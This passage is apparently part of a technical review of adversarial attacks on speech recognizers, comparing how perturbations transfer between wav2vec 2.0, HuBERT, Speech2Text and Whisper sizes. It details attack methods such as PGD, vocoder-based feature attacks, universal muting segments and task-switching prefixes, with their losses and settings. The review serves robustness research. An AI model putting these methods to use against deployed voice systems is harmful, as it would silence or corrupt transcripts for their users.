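| Perturbation | Shift in wav2vec 2.0's features | WER |
|---|---|---|
| computed on wav2vec 2.0 | 81% | 19.2% |
| computed on HuBERT | 58% | 5.5% |
| random noise | 30% | 0.5% |

A perturbation that displaces HuBERT's features displaces those of wav2vec 2.0 almost twice as far as noise does. The two models are sensitive to some of the same changes in the sound, although they were pretrained on different tasks. The perturbations also degraded performance on eight other tasks that used the same features, including speaker identification and emotion recognition. Wu and colleagues did not include a supervised model either, so the overlap they found may not be specific to self-supervised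 pretraining.

If perturbations transfer because models share features, attacking those features directly should improve transfer. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, with Whisper small as the source and CTC recognizers based on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 as targets. Most ordinary waveform attacks transferred poorly and often left the WER close to its clean level. The team then altered the features of WavLM, a self-supervised model closely related to HuBERT, by up to 10% of their overall size, and converted them back to sound with a vocoder, a network that generates audio from features. They chose the changes to maximise Whisper small's loss. The resulting audio raised the WER to 39.8% on HuBERT and 42.1% on wav2vec 2.0.

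People could still understand the speech, transcribing it with a WER of 5.5%. But the vocoder rebuilds the whole recording, so the change is not comparable to a quiet perturbation with a fixed SNR. WavLM is also more closely related to the two targets than Whisper is, which could explain much of the gain. A control with random changes of the same size to WavLM's features would show how much of the damage depends on Whisper's gradients.

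*Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) added a loss on self-supervised features to attacks on DeepSpeech2, which raised their success on Whisper large-v3. Features from the lower layers helped more than those from the upper layers, which suggests that different recognizers are more alike in how they represent general sound patterns than in how they represent words. The perturbations were loud, with an SNR of only 8 to 15 dB, so it is unclear whether the method would help with quiet ones.

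There is also a rival explanation: self-supervised models may simply be easy to disturb. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, express the relevant condition for classifiers built on frozen pretrained models. A prediction is certain to survive an attack if

‖r‖₂ < m

where r is the movement of the features under the perturbation and m is their distance to the nearest decision boundary. In white-box attacks at 30 dB, they cut the accuracy of classifiers on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM from between 68% and 97% to between 0.5% and 7.5%. Large movements of this kind would make any attack more damaging, including a transferred one.

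However, fragility alone cannot explain the transfer. It can account for errors, but the target model produces the attacker's sentence only if its features move in a particular direction, which requires some similarity to the source model. Mousavi and colleagues did not test transfer between models, and they had no supervised model for comparison, so their results do not show that self-supervised models are unusually fragile. The feature-overlap explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. A proper test would compare overlap and transfer in two pairs of models with the same size and training audio, one pair pretrained without transcripts and the other trained with them.

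### From CTC models to Whisper

Most of these experiments stayed within self-supervised models. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether perturbations also transfer from these models to Whisper small. Its attack is untargeted and meant for live speech, where there is no time to optimize a perturbation for each sentence. Instead, a small trained network generates the perturbation in one pass, using the first one to four seconds of a recording, a transcript of that opening, and a language model's predicted next words. The output is three seconds of perturbation at 20 dB, which covers part of the speech that follows.

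Xie and colleagues trained the generator on one recognizer, then tested its perturbations on others without further training. They also tested a version in which the generator received the recognizer's own transcript of the upcoming words instead of a guess, and a universal perturbation that did not depend on the recording. The table gives average WERs over twelve combinations of opening length and delay.

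| Perturbation | On wav2vec 2.0 | On HuBERT | On Whisper small |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| generator trained on wav2vec 2.0 | 21.4% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| generator trained on HuBERT | 8.4% | 19.2% | 4.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 generator with actual words | 17.4% | – | 4.5% |
| universal, from wav2vec 2.0 | 13.3% | 8.5% | 4.6% |

Transfer between the two self-supervised models was substantial. The generator trained on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's WER by 54% as much as a generator trained on HuBERT itself. In the other direction, the figure was 33%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the pretraining task of wav2vec 2.0 produces simpler, more general features, while HuBERT's categories lead to more idiosyncratic decision boundaries. They did not test this, and Wu and colleagues found stronger transfer from HuBERT. In their experiment, perturbations from HuBERT caused 29% of the white-box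 increase on wav2vec 2.0, while those from wav2vec 2.0 caused only 7% of the white-box increase on HuBERT. Which model is the better source may depend on the attack rather than on a property of either model.

Almost nothing transferred to Whisper, whose average WER rose by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on the variant. The median WER within the perturbed three seconds was 0% in every test, so the surrounding clean audio was not masking a larger effect. The universal perturbation more than quadrupled HuBERT's WER but had almost no effect on Whisper, so the failure to transfer is not specific to the generator or to the language model's guesses.

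Xie and colleagues propose several reasons, but their experiment cannot distinguish between them. One is that the decoder can use context to replace a damaged word with one that fits the sentence. But the decoder also tends to fall into repetition loops, which helps the attacker, so it probably protects Whisper only if the perturbation doesn't change a critical token.

They also point to the front end and the tokenizer. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the raw waveform, learn their own filters for it, and output characters, while Whisper takes a log-mel spectrogram and outputs pieces of words. A perturbation designed to disturb frame-by-frame character probabilities may have no equivalent effect on Whisper. Liao and colleagues found that most waveform attacks also transfer poorly in the other direction, from Whisper small to CTC models. But in both experiments the models also differ in training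 data and training method, so neither isolates the effect of the front end.

Xie and colleagues also suggest that Whisper's encoder can draw on clean speech before and after the perturbation, within its 30-second window. This seems less convincing, because the Transformer layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also use context from the whole recording. They also mention Whisper's much larger and more varied training set, which is at least a real difference between the models.

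The experiment has no generator trained on Whisper small itself, so it is unclear how much damage this kind of attack could do to Whisper under ideal conditions. Whisper small is not robust in general. When Liao and colleagues attacked it with 50 steps of PGD, using its own gradients, its WER rose from 4.8% to 61.1%.

The result also does not rule out the transfer of quiet perturbations from CTC models to a very different recognizer. Olivier and colleagues' perturbations were 10 dB quieter, yet they caused error rates of at least 63% in models without self-supervised pretraining. Olivier and colleagues optimized each perturbation for a particular recording, over thousands of steps and on two source models, whereas Xie and colleagues had to produce theirs in a single pass, without access to the speech it would cover. A slower attack from CTC models might do much better against Whisper, but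 Xie and colleagues did not try one.

### Implications for Whisper's own family

The closest parallel to fine-tuned Whisper models is the set of sibling models in the wav2vec 2.0 ablation, which also started from inherited weights. If Whisper behaves similarly, perturbations should transfer well from a base model to its derivatives, perhaps even when the attacker chooses the sentence to be transcribed. However, the wav2vec 2.0 experiment measured transfer between siblings rather than from a base model to its derivative. A pretrained wav2vec 2.0 cannot transcribe speech until it is fine-tuned, whereas the original Whisper can, so an attacker can compute the perturbation directly on the public checkpoint.

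Transfer between Whisper sizes is harder to predict. The sizes share no weights and learned from transcripts, so the feature-overlap explanation suggests that a chosen sentence should transfer less easily between them than between self-supervised models. The low success from wav2vec 2.0 Base to the Large models supports the same prediction. However, the original multilingual sizes share their training audio, and success among self-supervised models was highest when the pretraining audio was related. They also share a front end, a vocabulary and a type of decoder, so the barriers that Xie and colleagues propose would not apply.

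Whisper's scale further complicates the comparison. A recognizer trained on a few hundred hours of audiobooks may need only a narrow set of cues to reach a low WER. Whisper was trained on far more speech, in many languages, accents and recording conditions, so it may have needed a broader set, as a self-supervised model does. Two separately trained Whisper models could then share many features despite learning from transcripts. This is speculation, because none of these experiments separates the effect of the pretraining task from that of the amount and variety of audio.

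Whisper large and large-v2 would be a good test of whether targeted transfer requires self-supervised pretraining, because they have the same architecture and training audio, but apparently neither inherited the other's weights. If attacks that made one model output a chosen sentence transferred easily to the other at 30 dB, such pretraining could not be a requirement. If only untargeted errors transferred, Whisper would look more like the nine copies of DeepSpeech.

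## Input-specific perturbations across Whisper sizes

The original multilingual Whisper sizes share training audio but no weights. The target's WER alone is a poor measure of transfer between them, because some sizes are much easier to disrupt than others, whatever the attack. White-box attacks measure this difference.

### White-box attacks by size

Olivier and Raj attacked all five Whisper sizes soon after the models' release in 2022. In the table, the untargeted columns give the WER after 200 steps of PGD. The last two columns show how many of 17 recordings the models transcribed as the attack's target sentence, and the average SNR the attack needed.

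| Model | Clean WER | Untargeted, 35 dB | Untargeted, 40 dB | Targeted successes | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 5.8% | 103% | 96.1% | 14 | 36.6 dB |
| base | 3.4% | 90.3% | 80.4% | 13 | 35.1 dB |
| small | 2.0% | 75.4% | 61.5% | 9 | 32.0 dB |
| medium | 1.5% | 49.5% | 38.9% | 11 | 29.5 dB |
| large | 1.6% | 45.3% | 34.1% | 14 | 26.6 dB |

At 40 dB, tiny makes almost as many errors as there are words, while large makes about one for every three words. Most of the improvement comes between tiny and medium, and large is less than five percentage points better than medium. The English-only models also improve with size, with word error rate falling from 87.8% for tiny.en to 39.3% for medium.en.

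The targeted attack succeeded as often on large as on tiny, but it needed about ten times as much perturbation power relative to the speech. Olivier and Raj say they counted only successes with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB, but the averages for medium and large are below that, so they cannot have applied the rule to every model. Size is not the only reason for the difference in power, because the attack on medium.en worked on 13 recordings at an average of 40.5 dB, 11 dB quieter than on the equally large multilingual medium. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may make it harder to force the model to output a chosen sentence.

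Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, later ran untargeted PGD on more speech and included large-v2. They averaged the increase in WER over attacks between 10 and 40 dB. On LibriSpeech, the average increase was 97 percentage points for base, 71 for small, 52 for medium and 44 for large-v2. On TED talks, larger models did better only up to medium, where WER rose by 61 points, compared with 64 for large-v2. The gap between sizes was widest on Spanish audiobooks, where WER rose by 270 points for tiny and 65 for large-v2.

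These differences make raw WERs misleading when the target models have different sizes. Suppose a perturbation at 40 dB raises the WER to 30% on both tiny and large. On tiny, that rise is 27% of the increase that Olivier and Raj's white-box attack caused, which would be modest transfer. On large, it is 87%, so the transferred perturbation would do nearly as much damage as one computed on large itself. Conversely, a perturbation that achieved half of the white-box increase on each model would give a WER of 51% on tiny and only 18% on large. Someone who saw only those two WERs might conclude that attacks don't transfer to large.

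### Between tiny and base

The most direct test of transfer between Whisper sizes covers only the two smallest. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*, computed untargeted perturbations on tiny and tested them on base, and vice versa. They used 500 recordings each from LibriSpeech and LJSpeech, ran each attack for 50 steps, and capped the perturbations to give an average SNR of 30 or 35 dB.

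Besides PGD, they tried three variants that might keep a perturbation from overfitting its source model:

- The momentum attack adds a momentum term, as Nafez and colleagues do.
- The variance-tuned attack also corrects each gradient using the gradients at slightly varied inputs nearby.
- The speech-aware attack uses a voice activity detector to find the speech, and sets the gradient to zero elsewhere. The perturbation therefore leaves the silence at the beginning and end of a recording unchanged.

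The next table gives the target model's WER on LibriSpeech at 30 dB. The percentage in brackets is the increase in WER from the transferred attack as a share of the increase from the same attack computed on the target itself.

| Attack | Tiny to base | Base to tiny |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.8% (50%) | 53.5% (55%) |
| momentum | 56.0% (65%) | 53.8% (52%) |
| variance-tuned | 47.3% (56%) | 51.1% (49%) |
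| speech-aware | 48.1% (55%) | 51.2% (48%) |

Three of the four attacks transfer better from base to tiny when measured by WER alone, but three of the four transfer better from tiny to base when measured by the share of the white-box increase. The differences are small on both measures, and the safest reading is that each direction retains about half of the damage. At 35 dB the shares fall to between 35% and 46%. Loudness does not explain the errors, since white noise at 30 dB left both models within 0.2 points of their clean WER.

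Gao and colleagues also tested three sizes of Speech2Text (S2T), a separately developed family of recognizers. Like Whisper, S2T models are encoder-decoder Transformers that take a log spectrogram with 80 frequency bands as input. This makes them close to the unrelated comparison model needed to test whether shared training affects transfer. At 30 dB, perturbations from tiny and base achieved 11% to 26% of the white-box increase on the S2T models, compared with 48% to 65% between tiny and base.

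Transfer in the reverse direction was even weaker for ordinary PGD. Perturbations from S2T produced 6% to 14% of the white-box increase on the two Whisper models. That is still more than Xie and colleagues found with a different kind of attack, where perturbations from CTC models barely changed Whisper small's WER. A similar front end and decoder may therefore help a little, but they don't explain the much stronger transfer between tiny and base. Shared training audio is a likely reason, but tiny and base also share a vocabulary and finer details of their architecture, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the audio.

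The speech-aware attack made little difference between tiny and base, but it helped considerably when S2T was the source. On LibriSpeech at 30 dB, perturbations from the large S2T model raised Whisper tiny's WER to 18.1% with PGD and 36.1% with the speech-aware version. On LJSpeech, the gain for the same pair was much smaller, from 15.0% to 20.7%. The improvement is surprising because the mask can only remove perturbation. One possible explanation is that an unrestricted attack raises the source model's loss partly by altering silence, which doesn't affect other models in the same way. Gao and colleagues did not test this.

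Some of the published figures look like copying errors. The WERs under white noise at 30 dB are identical for LibriSpeech and LJSpeech on all five models, and so is the result for PGD from Whisper tiny to the small S2T model. Small differences between attacks therefore deserve little weight, but the contrast between the two model families appears on both datasets. On LJSpeech, the shares at 30 dB were 39% to 54% between Whisper models and 9% to 23% from Whisper to S2T.

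A bigger limitation is that tiny and base are similar. Base has less than twice as many parameters as tiny, and both are easy to attack. Large has about 21 times as many parameters as base and resists white-box attacks far better, so the 50% figure may not apply to it.

### From small to tiny and large

Liao and colleagues tested a wider gap in model size in 2026. They optimized audio on Whisper small and tested the same files on tiny and on large, which has more than six times as many parameters as small. Their main attack was the feature attack that also transferred to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

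The attack leaves the weights of both WavLM and the vocoder fixed. It adds a change δ to the feature vectors E(x) that WavLM computes from the recording x, and the vocoder V turns the result back into sound:

x′ = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖E(x)‖

The attack backpropagates Whisper small's loss on x′ through the recognizer and the vocoder to the features, and uses the resulting gradient to adjust δ. It makes 50 such adjustments, which take about ten seconds per recording on one GPU. The loss includes only tokens that stand for words, so the attack does not target Whisper's language or end-of-transcript tokens.

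A second term in the loss keeps the audio sounding natural by penalizing sound energy above 6,000 Hz and features that change abruptly over time. This term also helps the attack. When Liao and colleagues removed it, both the WER and the sound quality fell, possibly because the vocoder handles smooth, speech-like features better.

The feature attack produced a WER of 52.96% on Whisper large without any defense, compared with 75.4% on the source model. For tiny, Liao and colleagues report WERs of 64.9% on a version trained to resist adversarial audio and 54.8% on the ordinary model behind WaveGuard, a defense that processes the audio before recognition. The feature attack gave the highest WERs on both sizes, and Liao and colleagues describe the rival attacks as moderately effective at best on the undefended models. Across the Whisper and CTC targets, the feature attack's WER was on average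 26.6 percentage points higher than the strongest rival's.

The competing methods looked much stronger on Whisper small, the source model. The table below shows their WER on that model and their UTMOS, an automatic five-point estimate of how natural speech sounds.

| Attack | WER on Whisper small | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.8% | 3.76 |
| SlothSpeech, meant to slow the recognizer down | 39.5% | 3.46 |
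| PGD | 61.1% | 3.31 |
| feature attack | 75.4% | 3.59 |
| momentum | 77.7% | 2.52 |
| variance-tuned | 78.8% | 2.53 |
| muting segment | 99.5% | 3.73 |

Damage to the source model is a poor guide to transfer. The muting segment ranks first in the table, yet Raina and colleagues found that it transfers poorly to other Whisper models. On four versions of Whisper small that Liao and colleagues trained to resist attacks, the variance-tuned attack fell to between 30% and 39%, while the feature attack stayed between 67% and 71%. Those defenses target changes to the waveform, so other kinds of attack have an advantage against them.

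### Is re-synthesized speech a fair comparison?

The SNR can't be used to compare the feature attack with the others, because the vocoder rebuilds the whole recording. The new wave's peaks may not line up with the original's, so subtracting one from the other can leave a large difference even if the two sound the same. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching "is not meaningful" across such different attacks. They instead discarded any settings that scored below 2.5 on UTMOS or either of two similar measures, and kept the remaining setting that most degraded Whisper small's transcription.

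This procedure allowed the waveform attacks to be loud. PGD and the momentum attack ended up with a cap of 0.02, nearly six times the cap that Gao and colleagues used for 30 dB. That cap corresponds to about 15 dB by Gao and colleagues' conversion and about 26 dB by Olivier and Raj's, so decibel figures from different papers may not match.

Even so, the PGD attack was surprisingly weak. On the same model, Olivier and Raj reached a WER of 89.8% with a cap of 0.005. They ran 200 steps rather than 50, but the extra steps are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Gao and colleagues' PGD also ran for 50 steps and reached 82.7% on Whisper base with a cap of 0.0035. A better-tuned waveform attack might also have transferred better, so some of the 26.6-point lead may come from the weakness of the PGD baseline.

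The transferred feature attack produces a WER of 53% on large, higher than the 45.3% from Olivier and Raj's white-box attack at 35 dB. A transferred attack cannot normally outdo a white-box attack of the same kind and strength, so the feature attack must have had more freedom to change the sound. Measuring how much of its effect transfers from small to large would require running the feature attack on large itself, which Liao and colleagues do not report.

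Their listening tests do show that the freedom reduces quality only slightly. Ten volunteers compared original and attacked recordings and could not tell them apart in 86% of the pairs. When they heard only the attacked version, they noticed no serious distortion in 92% of the samples, and they could transcribe it with few errors. Whisper small had a WER of only 6.6% on audio that went through the whole process without the attack loss, so passing speech through the vocoder is almost harmless, and the damage comes from the way the attack alters the features.

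Liao and colleagues also played 100 attacked recordings through a loudspeaker in a room and re-recorded them with smartphones. The WER was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for clean speech recorded the same way. An attack that depended on exact sample values would probably have lost more of its effect. This attack's robustness to re-recording may also help it work on other models.

The feature attack is therefore good evidence that an attacker with Whisper small can make Whisper large fail on speech that people understand, but weaker evidence about what the two models share. Whisper large made more errors than the CTC models (53% compared with 40% and 42%), even though the attack works through WavLM, which is more closely related to the CTC models. This fits with the stronger transfer within the Whisper family that Gao and colleagues found. But without a white-box figure for each target, part of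 the difference could be due to how easily the feature attack disturbs each model.

### Upward and downward

Attacking a small model takes less compute, so an attacker usually has a practical reason to craft perturbations on a small model and transfer them to a larger one. Transfer from large to small matters when the operator has chosen a small model for speed, for instance on a phone.

For Whisper, these experiments test transfer between tiny and base in both directions, and from small to tiny and large. Neither study used medium or large as a source, so they provide no large-to-small result to compare with the 53% for small to large, and they don't show whether a perturbation from large would do more damage to tiny than one from base does.

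Gao and colleagues tested transfer between all three S2T sizes in every direction, which gives a hint about transfer between Whisper sizes. The WERs below are for PGD on LibriSpeech at 30 dB.

| Pair of S2T models | Smaller to larger | Larger to smaller |
|---|---|---|
| small and medium | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| medium and large | 24.0% | 46.7% |
| small and large | 17.1% | 49.7% |

Perturbations from the larger model did more damage in every pair, and the asymmetry was greatest for the two models furthest apart in size. White-box PGD drove all three models to a WER of 100%, so the asymmetry is not obviously due to smaller models being more fragile. However, Gao and colleagues capped WER at 100%, which could hide differences in fragility. Perturbations from the large S2T model also transferred better to both Whisper models than those from the other S2T models, which suggests that they are more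 general.

If the same holds for Whisper, transfer would be harder in the direction attackers most often need. Tiny and base show no clear asymmetry, but they may be too close in size to reveal one. An attacker could also combine several small models as sources, as Olivier and colleagues did with wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues tried this across Whisper sizes.

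Both studies were also untargeted, so they don't show whether an attack that produces a chosen sentence can transfer between sizes. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) tested chosen commands on systems that included four Whisper sizes. For "call my wife", its transfer rate was 59% on base at an SNR of 13.6 dB, 88% on small at 17.9 dB, 91% on medium at 19.8 dB and 90% on large at 18.7 dB. So the larger models were easier to fool than base, even with quieter perturbations, which is the reverse of the white-box pattern.

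The loudness of these perturbations may be the reason. They have between 1% and 4% of the speech's power, at least ten times as much as they would at 30 dB. Like the loud samples for DeepSpeech, they may contain some of the command's own sound, which a more accurate recognizer would recognize better. Making targeted perturbations on one Whisper size at 30 dB or above and testing them on another would avoid most of this ambiguity.

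## Universal perturbations across Whisper sizes

An attacker can prepare a universal perturbation in advance and use it even on live speech. The best-studied one for Whisper, a short sound that makes the model return an empty transcript, almost always works on the model it was made for. But it does not transfer between sizes at all, unlike the input-specific perturbations that Gao and colleagues tested on tiny and base.

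### The muting segment

Raina and colleagues train their 0.64-second segment to make Whisper end the transcript before writing a word. Given training recordings x₁ to x_J, they look for the segment a that maximises

∏ⱼ P(first token = end token | a ⊕ xⱼ)

where ⊕ joins the segment to the start of the recording. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent changes only the segment. Training on 2,864 LibriSpeech utterances took about half an hour on one A100 graphics processor for tiny and more than eight hours for medium. It did not always work the first time. Raina and colleagues had to try two random starting points for base and three for base.en before they found a strong enough segment.

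Researchers trained a separate adversarial audio segment for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium in both multilingual and English-only versions, and tested them on 2,939 new utterances. Each segment made its own model return an empty transcript for between 97.8% and 99.7% of the utterances. The attack failed mostly on long utterances. On tiny, the failures averaged 75 words, compared with 18 for the rest. The segment still removed most of the words in these failures, and almost all of the errors were deletions rather than garbled text.

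The segments also worked on speech unlike the training set, emptying between 92.4% and 100% of transcripts of TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers' recordings.

To find out why, Raina and colleagues measured how sensitive the first token's probability was to small changes in the segment and in the speech. In successful attacks on tiny, it was about 170 times as sensitive to the segment as to the speech, while in failed attacks it was about twice as sensitive to the speech as to the segment. The speech after a successful segment therefore has almost no effect on the model, which explains why the choice of recording hardly matters. This finding gives no reason to expect the same segment to work on another model.

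A segment can fail even on the model it was trained on when the task changes. When Raina and colleagues set the multilingual models to translate French, German, Russian or Korean speech into English, tiny's segment still left at least 94% of the outputs empty, but medium's left only 11% to 51% empty. Only the speech and the language and task tokens at the start of the decoder's input had changed, not the weights.

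### No transfer between sizes

Raina and colleagues tested the segment trained on tiny against base, small and medium, and the segment trained on medium against tiny, base and small. The share of empty transcripts was 0.0% in all six tests, meaning at most one of the 2,939 utterances in each. The average transcript length was also the same as without an attack, to the nearest tenth of a word, so the transferred segments had no more effect than random noise.

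In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) found the same between tiny.en and small.en, using TED talks and segments with a quarter of the maximum amplitude. They also tested a looser goal, which they call partial suppression. This attack raises the end token's average log-probability over the first few positions instead of requiring the token to come first, so the model may write a few words before it stops.

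| Goal | Source | Target | Empty on source | Empty on target | Target's WER, clean | Target's WER, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | small.en | tiny.en | 94.8% | 0% | 36.3% | 35.3% |
| complete | tiny.en | small.en | 80.4% | 0% | 34.4% | 33.3% |
| partial | small.en | tiny.en | 22.5% | 0% | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| partial | tiny.en | small.en | 97.9% | 0% | 34.4% | 36.2% |

None of the four attacks transferred. The third row is a weak test because, as Wong and Shen say, training on small.en did not converge, so the attack had little effect that could transfer. The partial attack in the fourth row, however, worked very well on its source but had almost no effect on the target.

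These experiments used only 250 test clips, and most were run only once. The clean WERs are far above the 4% to 5% that Raina and colleagues report for the same models on TED talks, probably because Wong and Shen counted punctuation and capitalisation differences as errors. Wong and Shen also report a segment length of 0.64 seconds in the transfer test, but three of the four success rates on the source model match their results for 0.4 seconds. These problems cast little doubt on the zeros, which agree with the larger experiment.

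The zero transfer rates are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that less precise goals transfer better. Muting requires only one token, yet it transferred worse than Olivier and colleagues' attack, which added "But" to the start of the transcript and transferred 18% of the time. The two results are only loosely comparable, because their recognizers were more alike than Whisper sizes are and their perturbations were input-specific. Still, the number of tokens cannot be the only factor that affects transfer.

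Transfer may also depend on how unusual the target output is. "But" is an ordinary way to begin a sentence, whereas a model trained on transcribed speech is unlikely to end a transcript before writing any of it. On DeepSpeech, perturbations also transferred much better when the source model already assigned the target transcript a high probability. Partial suppression allows the end token to come after some text, but ending the transcript early is just as unnatural.

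Wong and Shen also found that muting can depend on a narrow part of the spectrum. Whisper's input contains frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Tiny.en's segment remained almost fully effective after a filter gradually removed frequencies above about 7,500 Hz, but it emptied only 35% of transcripts when the cut-off was 7,000 Hz. The top of this range carries little speech information, so separately trained models may have learned to treat it differently. Wong and Shen did not test this, and lower cut-offs did not weaken the attack further, so these frequencies are at most part of the explanation.

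### A token without a sound

Raina and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to the end token, which has no corresponding sound. All Whisper models have to link the word "zoo" to roughly the same sound, because people pronounce it that way. Nothing in training makes different models link the end token to the same sound, so each model ends up with its own set of sounds that happen to trigger it, and the attack finds one of them.

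They test this idea on the last step of the decoder, which produces a vector q, compares it with a stored vector wⱼ for each token j in the vocabulary, and selects the token with the largest product wⱼᵀq. If a recording of a word leads to a q close to that word's stored vector, tokens with similar vectors should sound similar. This is partly true. The nearest neighbours of "zoo" include "Z", "j" and "ch" in all four multilingual models. But the end token's five nearest neighbours include "Male" and "Pro" in tiny and "Everyone" and "sound" in medium, and no two models have any in common.

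The stored vectors of two models are not directly comparable, because they have different lengths and each model learned its own coordinates. Raina and colleagues therefore compare each token's position relative to other tokens. They take the set D of all tokens that begin with an English letter or a digit, and treat these as the tokens with a real sound. For any token r in model θ, the profile ρ(r; θ) lists the similarity between r's vector and the vector of every token in D. The distance between the token's profiles in models θ₁ and θ₂ is

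s(r) = ‖ρ(r; θ₁) − ρ(r; θ₂)‖₂

They compute this distance for every token in D and set the threshold two standard deviations above the average:

τ = mean of s over D + 2 · (standard deviation of s over D)

If the end token's distance is at most τ, its position is about as stable as an ordinary word's, and they expect that some segment can mute both models. The thresholds below follow from their published averages and standard deviations.

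| Multilingual pair | End token's distance | Ordinary tokens, mean ± SD | Threshold | Shared segment expected? | Measured transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny and base | 6.54 | 1.24 ± 0.35 | 1.94 | no | 0.0% |
| tiny and small | 4.57 | 5.46 ± 1.22 | 7.90 | yes | 0.0% |
| tiny and medium | 4.21 | 6.16 ± 2.04 | 10.24 | yes | 0.0% both ways |
| base and small | 9.67 | 5.51 ± 1.19 | 7.89 | no | not tested |
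| base and medium | 9.41 | 7.27 ± 2.12 | 11.51 | yes | 0.0% |
| small and medium | 3.52 | 3.03 ± 1.57 | 6.17 | yes | 0.0% |

Raina and colleagues conclude from these distances that the end token is far less consistent between models than ordinary tokens are. This holds for the English-only models but not for the multilingual ones. Five of the six English-only pairs exceed the threshold, the exception being base.en and medium.en (6.65 against a threshold of 7.16). Four of the six multilingual pairs fall below the threshold, and between tiny and medium the end token is more consistent than the average word. All four of these pairs still scored 0.0% in the transfer experiment.

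The zeros don't strictly refute the criterion, which concerns whether a shared segment exists, because training on tiny alone might find a different one. But the analysis was meant to explain those zeros, and among the multilingual pairs that Raina and colleagues tested, it does so only for tiny and base.

The test can mislead because s adds up small differences over many tokens. Suppose D contains 30,000 tokens and every similarity is 0.035 higher in one model than in the other. The distance is then 0.035 · √30,000 ≈ 6.1 for practically every token, close to the average for tiny and medium, even though each token still has the same neighbours in the same order. Such a uniform shift would raise the threshold for reasons unrelated to sound. The published figures don't show whether this happened, but it could explain why the ordinary tokens' average is five times as high for tiny and medium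 as for tiny and base.

The test also leaves out the encoder and most of the decoder. Two models could store the end token in the same relative position and still need different noise to produce it. Similarly, tiny and medium will both transcribe a spoken "zoo" correctly, but adversarial noise that makes tiny write "zoo" may have no effect on medium.

The end token may still transfer badly because it has no sound. If so, a prefix that produces a spoken phrase should transfer better between Whisper sizes than a muting segment does, which would be a more direct test. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) trained prefixes of about one second that make a recognizer write a phrase of the attacker's choice and then continue with the real speech. The attack succeeded 97.6% of the time on average over 13 recognizers from four families, including Whisper. This average shows that the method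 works on many kinds of recognizer, but not that a single prefix transfers between them.

### One segment for several models

An attacker who doesn't know which size a platform uses could train one segment on several sizes at once. Raina and colleagues tried this with the English-only models, starting either from random noise or from a segment that already muted one of the models. They kept the best of three runs for each setting. The table gives the share of empty transcripts.

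| Models used in training | Starting point | tiny.en | base.en | small.en | medium.en |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en, base.en | random | 99.4% | 0% | – | – |
| tiny.en, base.en | base.en's segment | 0% | 98.8% | – | – |
| tiny.en, base.en, small.en | random | 98.4% | 99.1% | 0% | – |
| tiny.en, base.en, small.en | small.en's segment | 0% | 0% | 99.2% | – |
| all four | random | 95.1% | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |

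No segment muted more than two models, and each segment muted a given model either almost always or almost never. Starting from an existing segment did not help, because the new segment still muted only the model that the existing one came from.

Training on tiny.en and base.en muted only tiny.en (first row), but adding small.en surprisingly produced a segment that muted both tiny.en and base.en (third row). A segment that mutes both models therefore exists, but the two-model training failed to find it. Training may also have missed shared segments for the other combinations, so the zeros in this table do not prove that a segment for all four sizes is impossible. More random starts might find one, especially since base.en needed three even when Raina and colleagues attacked it alone.

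These results also count against the distance test. For each of two pairs, tiny.en with base.en and tiny.en with medium.en, a single segment can mute both models, yet both pairs fail the test, with distances of 12.13 and 9.14 against thresholds of 6.30 and 5.94. The only English-only pair for which the test predicts a shared segment is base.en and medium.en, but none has been found yet, as the four-model training muted medium.en but not base.en. Raina and colleagues did not train jointly on the multilingual models, where the test predicts more shared segments.

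Each successful segment worked only on models used in its training, so although Raina and colleagues describe the segments as transferring between models, they are better described as white-box attacks on two models at once. Measuring transfer would require leaving one size out of the training and testing the segment on it, for example by training on tiny.en and base.en and testing on medium.en. Olivier and colleagues did this with self-supervised recognizers and found that a perturbation computed on two models worked well on others. It is not clear that the same approach would help with muting, since in most of these runs the segment did not even work on all of the models it was trained on.

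Joint training at least reduces an attacker's guesswork, since one segment can cover two of the four English-only sizes and the attacker can prepare another for small.en. Raina and colleagues point out that a platform could defend itself by running two different models and comparing their transcripts, but this takes more compute.

### Switching transcription to translation

Another universal prefix changes Whisper's task without removing the transcript. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) set Whisper medium to transcribe foreign speech and trained a prefix that made it translate into English instead. The training target for each recording was the model's own translation, so the prefix had to have the same effect as changing the task token, which the attacker cannot access.

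| Prefix | Amplitude cap | Length | Average probability that the output is English |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0% |
| weak | 0.02 | 0.64 s | 42.9% |
| medium | 0.2 | 0.64 s | 62.4% |
| strong | 2.0 | 5.12 s | 98.2% |

These results are for French speech, with probabilities from a language detector. The weak prefix has the same length and loudness cap as the segment that emptied 97.8% of Whisper medium's transcripts, so switching the task is much harder than silencing the model. The strong prefix is eight times as long and has practically no limit on loudness, because digital audio normally runs from −1 to 1. With strong prefixes, the probability of English was also above 95% for German, Russian and Korean speech.

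Whisper almost always either translated a recording fully or transcribed it as usual, and a stronger prefix increased the number of recordings it translated. If a prefix transferred weakly to another model size, that model would probably translate a small share of recordings into English rather than change its output slightly for all of them.

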